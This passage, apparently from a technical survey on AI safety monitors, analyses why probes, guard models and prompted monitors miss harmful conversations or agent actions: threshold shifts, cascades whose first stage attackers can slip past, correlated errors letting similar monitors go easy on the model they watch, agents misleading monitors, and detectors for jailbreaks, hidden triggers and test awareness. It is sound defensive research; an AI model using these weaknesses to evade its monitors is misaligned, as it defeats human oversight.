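Using a better scoring model produced most of the improvement. With hints, GPT-4.1 mini selected the harmful step in about 91% of the harmful transcripts in the main experiment, so the scoring model usually received the key evidence. The large gain is therefore good evidence that a monitor's capability limits how well it judges evidence, as well as how well it finds it. But the models come from different developers and differ in training as well as size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

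Averaging five separate scores for each transcript, which takes more computing time, also raised recall from 51% to 60% for Qwen3.6 Flash, from 43% to 49% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 18% to 22% for GPT-4.1 mini. Averaging reduces random variation between scores but does not let a monitor reason for longer about a difficult case.

Some failures depended more on the monitor's prompt than on its capacity. The researchers had another model add notes on how the agent might be misleading the monitor. GPT-4.1 mini had lower recall with sceptical notes than with neutral ones (14% against 31%), while GPT-5.4 mini had higher recall with sceptical notes (60% against 42%). For a prompted monitor, the prompt partly takes the place of training data in the earlier accounting, and a poor prompt can leave the monitor well short of the best rule it could apply.

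The smaller differences in these follow-up tests are unreliable because only about ten benign transcripts lie above each threshold. For example, removing the findings about unauthorised actions raised GPT-4.1 mini's recall from 18% to 30% but had little effect on its AUROC.

The main comparison may also overstate how much the hints help. The researchers refined the monitors' prompts to improve the complete system, then removed the instructions about hints to create the version without hints. They developed the hints on 200 other harmful transcripts from the same benchmark, in which the agent pursued one of four kinds of harmful goal. The scanner rules cover several of the actions those goals involve, so the gains might be smaller for kinds of harm the researchers hadn't anticipated.

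## Thresholds, cascades and second monitors

A monitor that has the evidence and the capacity to classify it may still miss failures, because the developer has to choose a threshold to turn its scores into decisions. A threshold high enough to keep false alarms manageable can lie above the scores of many harmful conversations, and one that suited last month's traffic may not suit today's. Developers can combine several monitors to catch more failures, which works best if the monitors make different mistakes.

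### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor has 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate, like the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested. The monitor catches 43 harmful conversations and misses 57. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign conversations, or about 10,000, so only one in 234 flagged conversations is harmful.

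Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. If π is the share of all conversations that are harmful (the base rate), r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In this example, precision is 0.43%. Raising recall to 55% would increase precision only to 0.55%, while halving the false positive rate would double it. For half of the flags to be correct at 43% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.004%. A flagged conversation is still 43 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, so the monitor is better suited to choosing conversations for a second check than to blocking them.

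Precision also changes when the mix of traffic changes, even if the monitor behaves as before. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this with a system that answers a request only when its confidence is high enough. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of its unchanged policy fell to 0.753. Adjusting the policy for the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

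The burden of false alarms also depends on how often a monitor decides. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe on a model that controls a simulated robot. The probe scores every step of a run and should give high scores shortly before a failure. In failed runs where a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, its AUROC was 0.972. But in runs with normal images, it raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. The warnings covered only 2.63% of the steps, but each run has many steps.

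Some of those warnings may have been correct, because the robot also failed in 43 of 100 runs with normal images. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same runs in which they counted the warnings, so new runs might produce more. The AUROC is also inflated, because the training and test runs shared tasks and starting positions. When the images jittered instead of being partly covered, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

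### Thresholds on new traffic

A threshold gives the intended false positive rate only on traffic like the examples used to set it. Suppose benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a 1% false positive rate. The table shows what happens if all the scores on new traffic shift up or down by the same amount and the threshold stays the same.

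| Change in all scores | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Up by 1 | 0.98 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Down by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

The monitor ranks examples equally well in all three cases, but it misses more than twice as many failures in the last case as in the first. A developer who looked only at the alarms might be pleased to see so few false ones.

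Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond AUROC*, using jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal computations. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 benign instructions from the Dolly dataset, then ran the detectors on benign prompts from real users. One detector compares a prompt's activations with those of known benign and malicious prompts. Its false positive rate on the real users' prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four language models. Chance alone can't explain this, since a threshold set on 200 prompts would usually give a rate between 2% and 8%.

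At the faulty threshold, the detector caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across 12 kinds on Llama 2, but it also flagged 23.6% of benign prompts in one of the sets from real users. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on real traffic instead, false positive rates came closer to the target, but recall was low on some kinds of attack despite a high AUROC. Changing the detectors' reference prompts to catch more of one kind of attack could reduce recall on others.

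New thresholds can be enough when the underlying signal still works after the shift. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that looks for hidden triggers by measuring how often a large model accepts a smaller model's guesses at its next tokens. On ordinary inputs, the average acceptance rate was about 0.68 for news summaries and 0.83 for mathematics problems. A single threshold can't suit both tasks, but inputs with and without triggers remained well separated.

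The earlier accounting holds the false positive rate fixed on the new traffic, so it leaves out losses from a misplaced threshold. Such a loss can look like a data limit, but the developer can remove it without retraining by setting the threshold on recent traffic. If failures are rare, the developer needs hardly any labels to do this. With 100 harmful conversations in a million, flagging the highest-scoring 1% of all traffic gives a false positive rate between 0.99% and 1%.

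### Language-model monitors of several sizes

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes on Llama 3.3 70B with language-model monitors of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The best language model had 55% recall. In the example of a million conversations, it would catch 12 more harmful ones than the best probe, with each raising 10,000 false alarms.

The ranking of the monitors depended on the metric. A prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a lower mean AUROC than the attention probe (0.877 vs. 0.916) but higher recall at a 1% false positive rate.

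Larger prompted models did better within each family. The paper gives two sets of AUROCs, and both rise with size. Between Llama's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.929 in one set and from 0.916 to 0.970 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, which reasoned before answering, reached about 0.96, no better than the higher figure for the 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this is because they had tuned those two models' prompts less and because models interpret "high-stakes" differently. The labels came from GPT-4o, so a monitor with a different but reasonable interpretation would score lower however capable it was.

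Kramár and colleagues prompted three Gemini 2.5 models (Flash Lite, Flash and Pro) to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Pro, the most capable, missed 16.01% of short attacks, while Flash missed 8.58%. Pro also missed more of the other four kinds of attack than Flash did. But it raised fewer false alarms on all four benign datasets, which suggests that it missed more attacks because it had a higher threshold for flagging them, not because it was worse at recognising them.

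The prompted models returned a decision without a score, so the researchers couldn't compare them at the same false positive rate. A rough calculation can separate strictness from ability. If each model has an internal score that follows normal distributions of equal width for benign and harmful inputs, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, is

d = z(1 − f) + z(1 − m),

where f is the false positive rate, m is the miss rate, and z converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Changing the threshold alters f and m but leaves d the same. The table applies this to three pairs of benign and harmful datasets from the study.

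| Model | Short security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | d, short inputs | d, multi-turn | d, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite | 25.50% | 11.37% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Flash | 14.09% | 8.58% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Pro | 6.71% | 16.01% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

By this estimate, Flash and Pro separate attacks from benign inputs equally well, but Pro has a stricter threshold. Flash Lite is worse on all three pairs, so its errors come from lower ability as well as a different threshold. More capacity seems to have helped up to Flash but not beyond it, at least with this prompt and the minimum amount of reasoning Pro allowed.

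The estimate is approximate because the benign datasets are small. Their percentages match whole numbers out of 149 short questions and 61 multi-turn conversations, so Pro raised about 11 fewer false alarms than Flash on the questions and about four fewer on the conversations. Developers can avoid the problem by getting a score from the prompted model. McKenzie and colleagues did this by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answers "high-stakes" and "low-stakes".

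### How a cascade works

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only where it is needed. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a probe gives each input a score p, and the developer sets two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If p ≤ τ₁, the cascade accepts the input as benign.
- If τ₁ < p < τ₂, a prompted language model decides.
- If p ≥ τ₂, the cascade flags the input without consulting the language model.

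Moving the thresholds apart sends more inputs to the language model and increases the cost. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two monitors per input, and e is the share of inputs that reach the second one, then the average cost is

C = C₁ + eC₂.

For example, suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the compute needed to run the protected model, and the second monitor uses as much compute as that model. Sending 5% of inputs to the second monitor brings the total added compute to 5.1%.

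A cascade can also reduce false alarms. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are harmful, and the first monitor passes on 90 of them along with 5% of the benign ones, or about 50,000. If the second monitor flags 80% of the harmful conversations it receives and 0.2% of the benign ones, the service catches 72 harmful conversations and raises 100 false alarms. The probe alone caught 43 and raised 10,000 false alarms.

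In the Gemini experiment, a cascade that sent about 8% of inputs to Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Past some point, sending more inputs to the language model increased the error. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every cost level, although Pro's fixed strictness may partly explain that. The error bars overlap for most of these comparisons.

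McKenzie and colleagues sent the second monitor, a language model, the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two monitors' scores. The combination usually did better than either monitor alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. But the probe did not improve the best performance of the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, and adding a prompted 1-billion-parameter model made the results much worse.

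Choosing cases near the median made sense because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only 100 conversations in a million are harmful, the median conversation is plainly benign and the doubtful cases lie near the top of the ranking. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend their selection rule for real use.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues treated conversations that scored below a single threshold as harmless and sent the rest to their strongest classifier. The first stage was either a probe or a retrained final layer, and both versions reduced the compute needed for monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different errors, so the first stage removed many conversations that the second would have flagged wrongly and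 few that it would have flagged correctly.

Anthropic later tested a similar design on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that a probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. The system then combined the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe, and flagged 0.05% of traffic. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the system.

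### What the first stage lets through

If the first monitor confidently passes a harmful conversation, the second never gets to judge it. The recall of a cascade that flags only what both stages flag is

R = R₁ × R₂,

where R₁ is the share of harmful conversations that the first stage passes on and R₂ is the share of those that the second stage flags. In the example above, R₁ is 90%, so even a perfect second monitor would miss ten of the 100 harmful conversations. Replacing it with a larger model can recover at most 18 of the 28 misses.

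The developer can lower the first monitor's threshold so that it passes more traffic to the second. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes could work as first filters at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, where recall is much higher than at 1%. But the second monitor would then have to process 20% to 40% of the traffic, several times as much as in Anthropic's system.

A lower threshold doesn't help much with failures that the first monitor ranks as especially safe. McKenzie and colleagues found that ethical language could mislead their probe, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". The guard models in the MOOD experiment flagged insecure code less often than ordinary safe conversations. A first monitor with that fault would pass almost no insecure code to the second, so the data limit of a small monitor can also limit the whole system.

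Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that their results on a fixed set of attacks may not hold if attackers can find prompts that reliably get past the weaker first stage.

Developers can look for these misses by sending the second monitor a random sample of the conversations that the first one passed, but finding rare failures requires a large sample. If ten harmful conversations remain among a million, a 1% sample has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

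### Two monitors with shared errors

Another arrangement runs both monitors on everything and flags a conversation if either one does. If the monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful conversations, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Suppose each monitor alone misses 20 of 100 harmful conversations. The table shows how many get through when a flag from either monitor is enough, and how many get through a cascade that requires both to flag.

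| Correlation between misses | Missed if either can flag | Missed if both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 36 |
| 0.07 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.56 | 13 | 27 |
| 1 (identical) | 20 | 20 |

Independent misses help a pair of monitors when a flag from either is enough, but they hurt when both must flag, because a miss by either one then lets the failure through. A cascade requires both to flag, so the benefit that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute to different errors comes from false alarms, which survive only if both monitors make them. When either monitor can flag, false alarms add up, so a fair test compares the pair with a single monitor set to the pair's combined false positive rate.

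Capable language models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs.

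Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and they are independent, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Error consistency is (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the observed share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two models with 90% accuracy should match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to use the models' answer probabilities and applied it to 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, including models from different developers.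 The paper also found that language models judging answers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after controlling for accuracy. A monitor that closely resembles the model it monitors may therefore be too lenient towards it.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

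Shared errors reduce the value of a large panel. If k monitors have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent monitors. This can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 for a correlation of 0.56. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one, and the majority vote was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

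Wrong reference labels may account for part of the measured correlation, because every model that answers a mislabeled item correctly is marked wrong. None of these studies measured misses at a fixed false positive rate, so a correlation of 0.56 is only a rough guide to how two safety monitors would behave.

Adding weaker models that make different errors can help more than adding another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. On the safety dataset, a majority vote of six leading and five open models was 71.3% accurate, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models above. But on the general benchmark, the three leading models were more accurate, with 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the larger panel.

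When two monitors are combined, a difference in type may matter more than a difference in size. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the scores that a probe and two fine-tuned classifiers gave to attempted jailbreaks. All three had learned from the same kind of data, but the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The MOOD ensemble of five guard models, which differed only in their training runs, brought little or no gain.

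## Telling a data limit from a capacity limit

A developer whose monitor misses a kind of failure can collect new training examples or build a larger monitor. A ceiling test helps the developer choose by estimating how well the current monitor could do with the right training examples. The test requires labelled examples of the failure, so the developer can't run it on a failure nobody has seen yet.

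### The ceiling test

The test has four steps:

1. Collect labelled harmful and benign examples from the shifted distribution and divide them into five parts.
2. Train a new copy of the monitor on four parts and score it on the fifth. The design, the underlying model, the layer and the training settings stay the same as before.
3. Repeat until each part has served once as the test set.
4. Score the original monitor on the same examples, at the same false positive rate.

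If the new copy does much better than the original, the monitor can express a good rule, but its original training data led it to a worse one. For example, the attention probe caught nearly all long attacks after training on long inputs. If the new copy also does badly, the cause may be limited capacity, missing evidence, wrong labels or too few examples.

The test gives a lower bound on what the monitor could do. Let R_ceiling be the true recall of the retrained monitor on the shifted distribution. Training always returns one of the rules that the monitor can express, so

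R_ceiling ≤ R_best.

In the earlier accounting, this means that

data limit ≥ R_ceiling − R,

capacity limit + evidence limit ≤ 1 − R_ceiling.

In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful conversations, the trained monitor caught 400 and its best possible rule would catch 900. A ceiling test with a few hundred examples might find a rule that catches 850. The developer would then know that the data limit accounts for at least 450 of the 600 misses, and that capacity and evidence together account for at most 150. The true figures are 500 and 100. The developer can check whether the bound is likely to be loose by training on a quarter, half and all of the new examples. If recall is still rising between half and all of the examples, the true ceiling is higher.

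A measured ceiling can also be too high because of chance in a small test set, a shortcut in the new data, or overlap between training and test examples. *PRISM* (2026) audited a published probe for detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. In the released code, 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training set.

### Reasons for a low ceiling

Sometimes a developer can calculate a capacity limit directly. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) studies a monitor that checks an agent's actions against eight fixed rules, derived from attacks on GPT-4o mini. The attack patterns for some Gemini models were so varied that no set of eight rules could catch more than 31% of them. The actual monitor caught 18 to 21 percentage points less than that, partly because its rules were suited to GPT-4o mini's attacks. Replacing the eight rules could recover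 some of that loss, but catching more than 31% would require additional rules.

Wrong labels can make a good monitor look incapable. Suppose 10% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random. A monitor that perfectly separates harmful from benign conversations would have a measured AUROC of only 0.90. At a 1% false positive rate, its measured recall would be about 9%, because a tenth of the conversations labeled benign are actually harmful, and flagging more than a tenth of all harmful conversations would push the measured false positive rate above 1%.

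Some concepts also have no agreed labels. McKenzie and colleagues had people judge whether conversations were high-stakes. Two reviewers agreed on 78% of cases overall, but on only 58% in a multilingual set of attempts to provoke harmful replies. In another of their datasets, the stakes depended on facts outside the conversation. Looking up a share price may be routine for a student and high-stakes for a trading company, so a monitor without information about who is asking faces an evidence limit.

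If none of these explanations fits, the developer can repeat the ceiling test with a larger monitor. A clearly higher score suggests a capacity limit. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a low score for a linear probe shows only that a linear rule can't detect the property at that layer. Another layer or a non-linear probe might still work.

### Learning curves for three concepts

Checkervarty ran ceiling tests on Gemma 3 27B for three kinds of probe, which detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The tests cover 14 distributions with 6,462 conversations in total.

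Four language models wrote the synthetic training data. A general prompt gave them only a definition of the concept and one example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the test distributions. For synthetic data, the AUROCs are also averaged over the four models that wrote it.

| | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Follows instruction |
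|---|---|---|---|
| Test distributions | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 590 examples, general prompt | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 590 examples, detailed prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Ceiling | 0.981 | at least 0.984 | 0.980 |
| Median half-gain size | 22 | 22 | 164 |

The ceiling for harmful replies is marked "at least" because the score was still rising at the largest training size. All three ceilings are about 0.98, so the same linear design on the same model can rank nearly all the test examples correctly. For the instruction probes, replacing the general prompt with the detailed one closed about half the gap to the ceiling, with no change to the probe.

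To measure how many examples each probe needs, Checkervarty trained on between 10 and 590 examples and fitted a curve to the results:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

Here A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size m is the number of examples that gives half the total improvement.

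Suppose L is 0.5, U is 0.9 and k is 1. A probe trained on 80 examples then has an AUROC of 0.81 if the half-gain size is 22, and 0.63 if it is 164. More examples of the same sort would raise either AUROC towards a limit of 0.9. If the ceiling is 0.98, gaining the last 0.08 requires different examples. A learning curve therefore separates the part of the data limit that more examples of the same sort would remove from the part that requires different ones.

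The fitted values for single curves are imprecise. For a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten, so the medians are more reliable.

The concept and the test distribution together explained 42% to 45% of the variation in log half-gain size. The model that the probe reads explained only 1% to 2%, although the four models ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters. That figure may understate the effect of model size because the analysis excludes flat curves, most of which were for instruction probes that never performed better than chance.

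### Transfer between kinds of conversation

An instruction probe might need more data because each kind of instruction failure is harder to learn, or because examples of one kind don't help with the others. Checkervarty separated these explanations by treating each test distribution as one kind of conversation and comparing three training sets: examples of the target kind alone, the full mixture, and the mixture without the target kind. Three statistics summarise the results:

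- **R** (not the recall R used above) is the half-gain size with the mixture divided by the half-gain size with the target kind alone. It is 1 if every kind helps equally, and about the number of kinds if only the target's own examples help.
- **G** is the share of the mixture's AUROC gain that remains after removing the target kind.
- **T** is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

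In the next table, each cell gives the median for generated examples followed by the median for real ones.

| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Follows instruction | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

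With generated data, each kind needs about 7 to 11 examples of its own to get half the gain, for every concept. The concepts differ mainly in transfer, which is how much training on one kind helps with another. A probe trained to spot high-stakes medical notes also does well on high-stakes chats, but one trained to spot unjustified refusals learns little about replies that contradict a document. Instruction probes have a larger half-gain size than the other two types, and differences in transfer explain 79% of that gap with generated data and 66% with real data.

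The number of kinds can't explain the pattern by itself. High-stakes conversations came in four kinds that look very different, including medical reports and tool calls, but R was still close to 1.

A developer can use T to plan a dataset before seeing any real traffic. Checkervarty proposes the estimate

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is the number of kinds. For six kinds and a T of 0.59, the estimate is 5.1, so the mixture would need about five times as many examples as one kind alone. The estimate came within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 distributions with real data, but on only 8 of 13 with generated data.

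The estimate covers only the kinds of conversation the developer has listed. Data about those kinds may do little to help the monitor with a kind missing from the list, as with insecure code in the MOOD experiment.

Generated examples were also lower in quality than real ones. For every distribution, the fitted curve approached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 with real examples of the same kind. With generated examples of that kind, the median level it approached was between 0.84 and 0.96. For one distribution, the final AUROC varied by 0.23 depending on which of five prompts the generator was given.

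### Two cautions about these ceilings

A high ceiling may partly reflect a shortcut. The four distributions of harmful replies have a mean ceiling of at least 0.984, so each one's ceiling must be at least 0.936. On one of them, drawn from the HH-RLHF conversations, probes trained on synthetic data averaged only 0.736. This large gap may overstate the data limit, because this is the only one of the four in which harmful and harmless replies mostly answer different prompts. A probe trained on it could do well by recognising the topic of the request. Claude Opus 5 also audited contested examples from this set and rejected about a sixth of the labels, mostly because they reflected the user's request rather than the reply. The probes trained on synthetic data may therefore have learned a rule closer to the intended one than the probes used to measure the ceiling did.

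The mean AUROC of instruction probes on Llama 3.2 1B rose by only 0.06 as the training data grew from 10 to 590 examples from the detailed prompts. Probes trained on the same data for models with 8 and 12 billion parameters were still improving beyond 350 examples. The 1B result looks like a capacity limit, since a very small model may not represent instruction-following in a form that a linear probe can use.

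Checkervarty reports ceilings from real examples only for Gemma 3 27B. On that model, 300 real examples gave a mean AUROC of 0.969, while 590 synthetic ones gave 0.84. The small model's flat curve shows that this synthetic data didn't work on it, but real examples might have. A ceiling test on the small model would take little compute and would show whether data or capacity is the limit.

### Filtered synthetic data and deployment examples

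McKenzie and colleagues made their synthetic data more carefully, and their probes transferred fairly well. When they asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages, the messages relied on telltale words. They then had it write pairs of high- and low-stakes situations with the same subject and type of user. From each pair, GPT-4o wrote two messages that were as similar as possible, in one of four languages and with a set tone, length and style.

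The researchers filtered the messages in two ways. GPT-4o scored the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and they removed messages with scores from 4 to 7 or with low-confidence scores. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words that appear in a message, and removed the messages with the most revealing words. About 8,000 messages remained.

The probe reached an AUROC above 0.99 on synthetic test data and 0.916 on six outside datasets. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse on the outside data, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. But it still relied partly on word cues. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit" doors as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency".

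McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues then trained the synthetic-data probe further on examples from the target distributions. In a summary of the work, they report that 32 labelled examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. That was better than any prompted model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. By the bound above, applied to AUROC, at least two thirds of the original probe's shortfall from a perfect score was due to a data limit.

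Moving the probe to a larger model helped only modestly by comparison. Mean AUROC was 0.887 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.913 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.916 on Llama 3.3 70B. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters therefore helped about as much as 32 target examples, although this comparison is loose because the experiment with target examples left out two of the six datasets.

Even with 256 target examples, a probe first trained on synthetic data did better than one trained on the target examples alone. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with fine-tuned language models, so their results don't show whether larger monitors gain as much from a few examples.

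### Retraining only the last layer

A guard model can fail a new test because its internal features lack the relevant information, or because its last layer gives that information too little weight. Retraining only the last layer can distinguish these cases. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson developed this method for ordinary image and text classifiers in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained a network in the usual way, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one on a small dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

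| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The large gains on the two image datasets show that the networks had already learned useful features for the minority groups. In another experiment, a network trained on Waterbirds with no minority examples had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%.

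Kirichenko and colleagues also revisited the images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. A new last layer could not recover the photograph's content with high accuracy when the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, but it could when 1% of the training images broke the correlation. So even if the finished classifier still relies on the shortcut, a few counterexamples can lead the network to learn features that a developer can use later.

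A successful test is more informative than a failed one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks can discard important information before the last layer. Retraining on features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Jiao and Anderson (2026) found something similar in guard models in *Agent Safety From Within*. They built pairs of agent transcripts with identical messages and actions. In one transcript of each pair, the description of the called tool lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. Three guard models ranked these pairs no better than chance, but a single direction in their intermediate layers, estimated from other pairs, ranked up to 94% of these pairs correctly. The signal weakened towards the final layer, where a guard model produces its answer.

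As a control, the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called. The internal signal then fell to near chance, so it wasn't just a reaction to missing text. The guard models had the evidence and a usable representation of it, and separating these pairs did not require a larger model.

If the features seem to be missing, it may help to change the prompt before changing the model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that asking a model to classify an input made its activations easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels had no meaning.

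### Control tasks and word baselines

A large probe can do well by learning the task itself from its training examples, even if the activations contain little more than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. No general rule connects the words to their labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

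selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was much better at memorising. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the network to ten hidden units removed much of its ability to memorise, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

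Researchers disagreed about how to use the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that choosing probes for selectivity penalises memorising without good reason. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell when the probe read a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Memorising harms a monitor only if it lowers recall on new traffic. Control tasks are most useful for checking whether a larger probe's extra accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe.

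Recent studies of probes often use a simpler control, shuffling the labels. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 training examples, so it could memorise the examples. The researchers shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times to see what scores chance would produce. *The Model's Tell* (2026) did the same for probes that detect attempts to extract a hidden prompt, and got AUROCs near 0.50.

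Shuffling the labels is a good check for chance results and some mistakes in the procedure, but it can't show that a probe has learned the intended feature. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so a probe of any size should score about 0.50 on new examples. A probe that classifies prompts by whether they are questions would also pass, because after shuffling neither its shortcut nor the real feature predicts the labels. Hewitt and Liang's control task has a similar weakness. High selectivity shows that a probe isn't just memorising words, but the probe may still have learned a shortcut.

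A baseline that uses only the words, like the one Wang, Wei and colleagues ran beside their harmfulness probes, is a better check for one common type of shortcut. The test-awareness probe that *PRISM* audited had a published accuracy of 95.1%, but a bag-of-words classifier reached 96.5% on the same sentences, with "test" and "hypothetical" among its strongest clues. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends such a baseline for every safety probe, on at least one dataset that the probe wasn't trained on. Its own probes clearly beat the word baseline on held-out prompts from their training dataset, but their advantage was much smaller on an independent dataset.

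### Two sizes and two training sets

A ceiling test changes only the data. To learn whether size also matters, and whether it matters more with better data, a developer can train a small and a large monitor on each of two datasets. The original dataset has no examples of the failure, and the matched dataset includes some from the shifted distribution. The developer then tests all four monitors on the same held-out examples at the same false positive rate.

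Jiao and Anderson's experiment comes close to this design. They trained two classifiers on the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model, a linear probe on a single layer and a classifier that combined information from many layers, and tested both on six agent-safety benchmarks. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe cases.

| Classifier | Trained without the test benchmark | Trained on all six benchmarks |
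|---|---|---|
| Single-layer probe | 62.6 | 80.7 |
| Multi-layer classifier | 65.7 | 86.2 |

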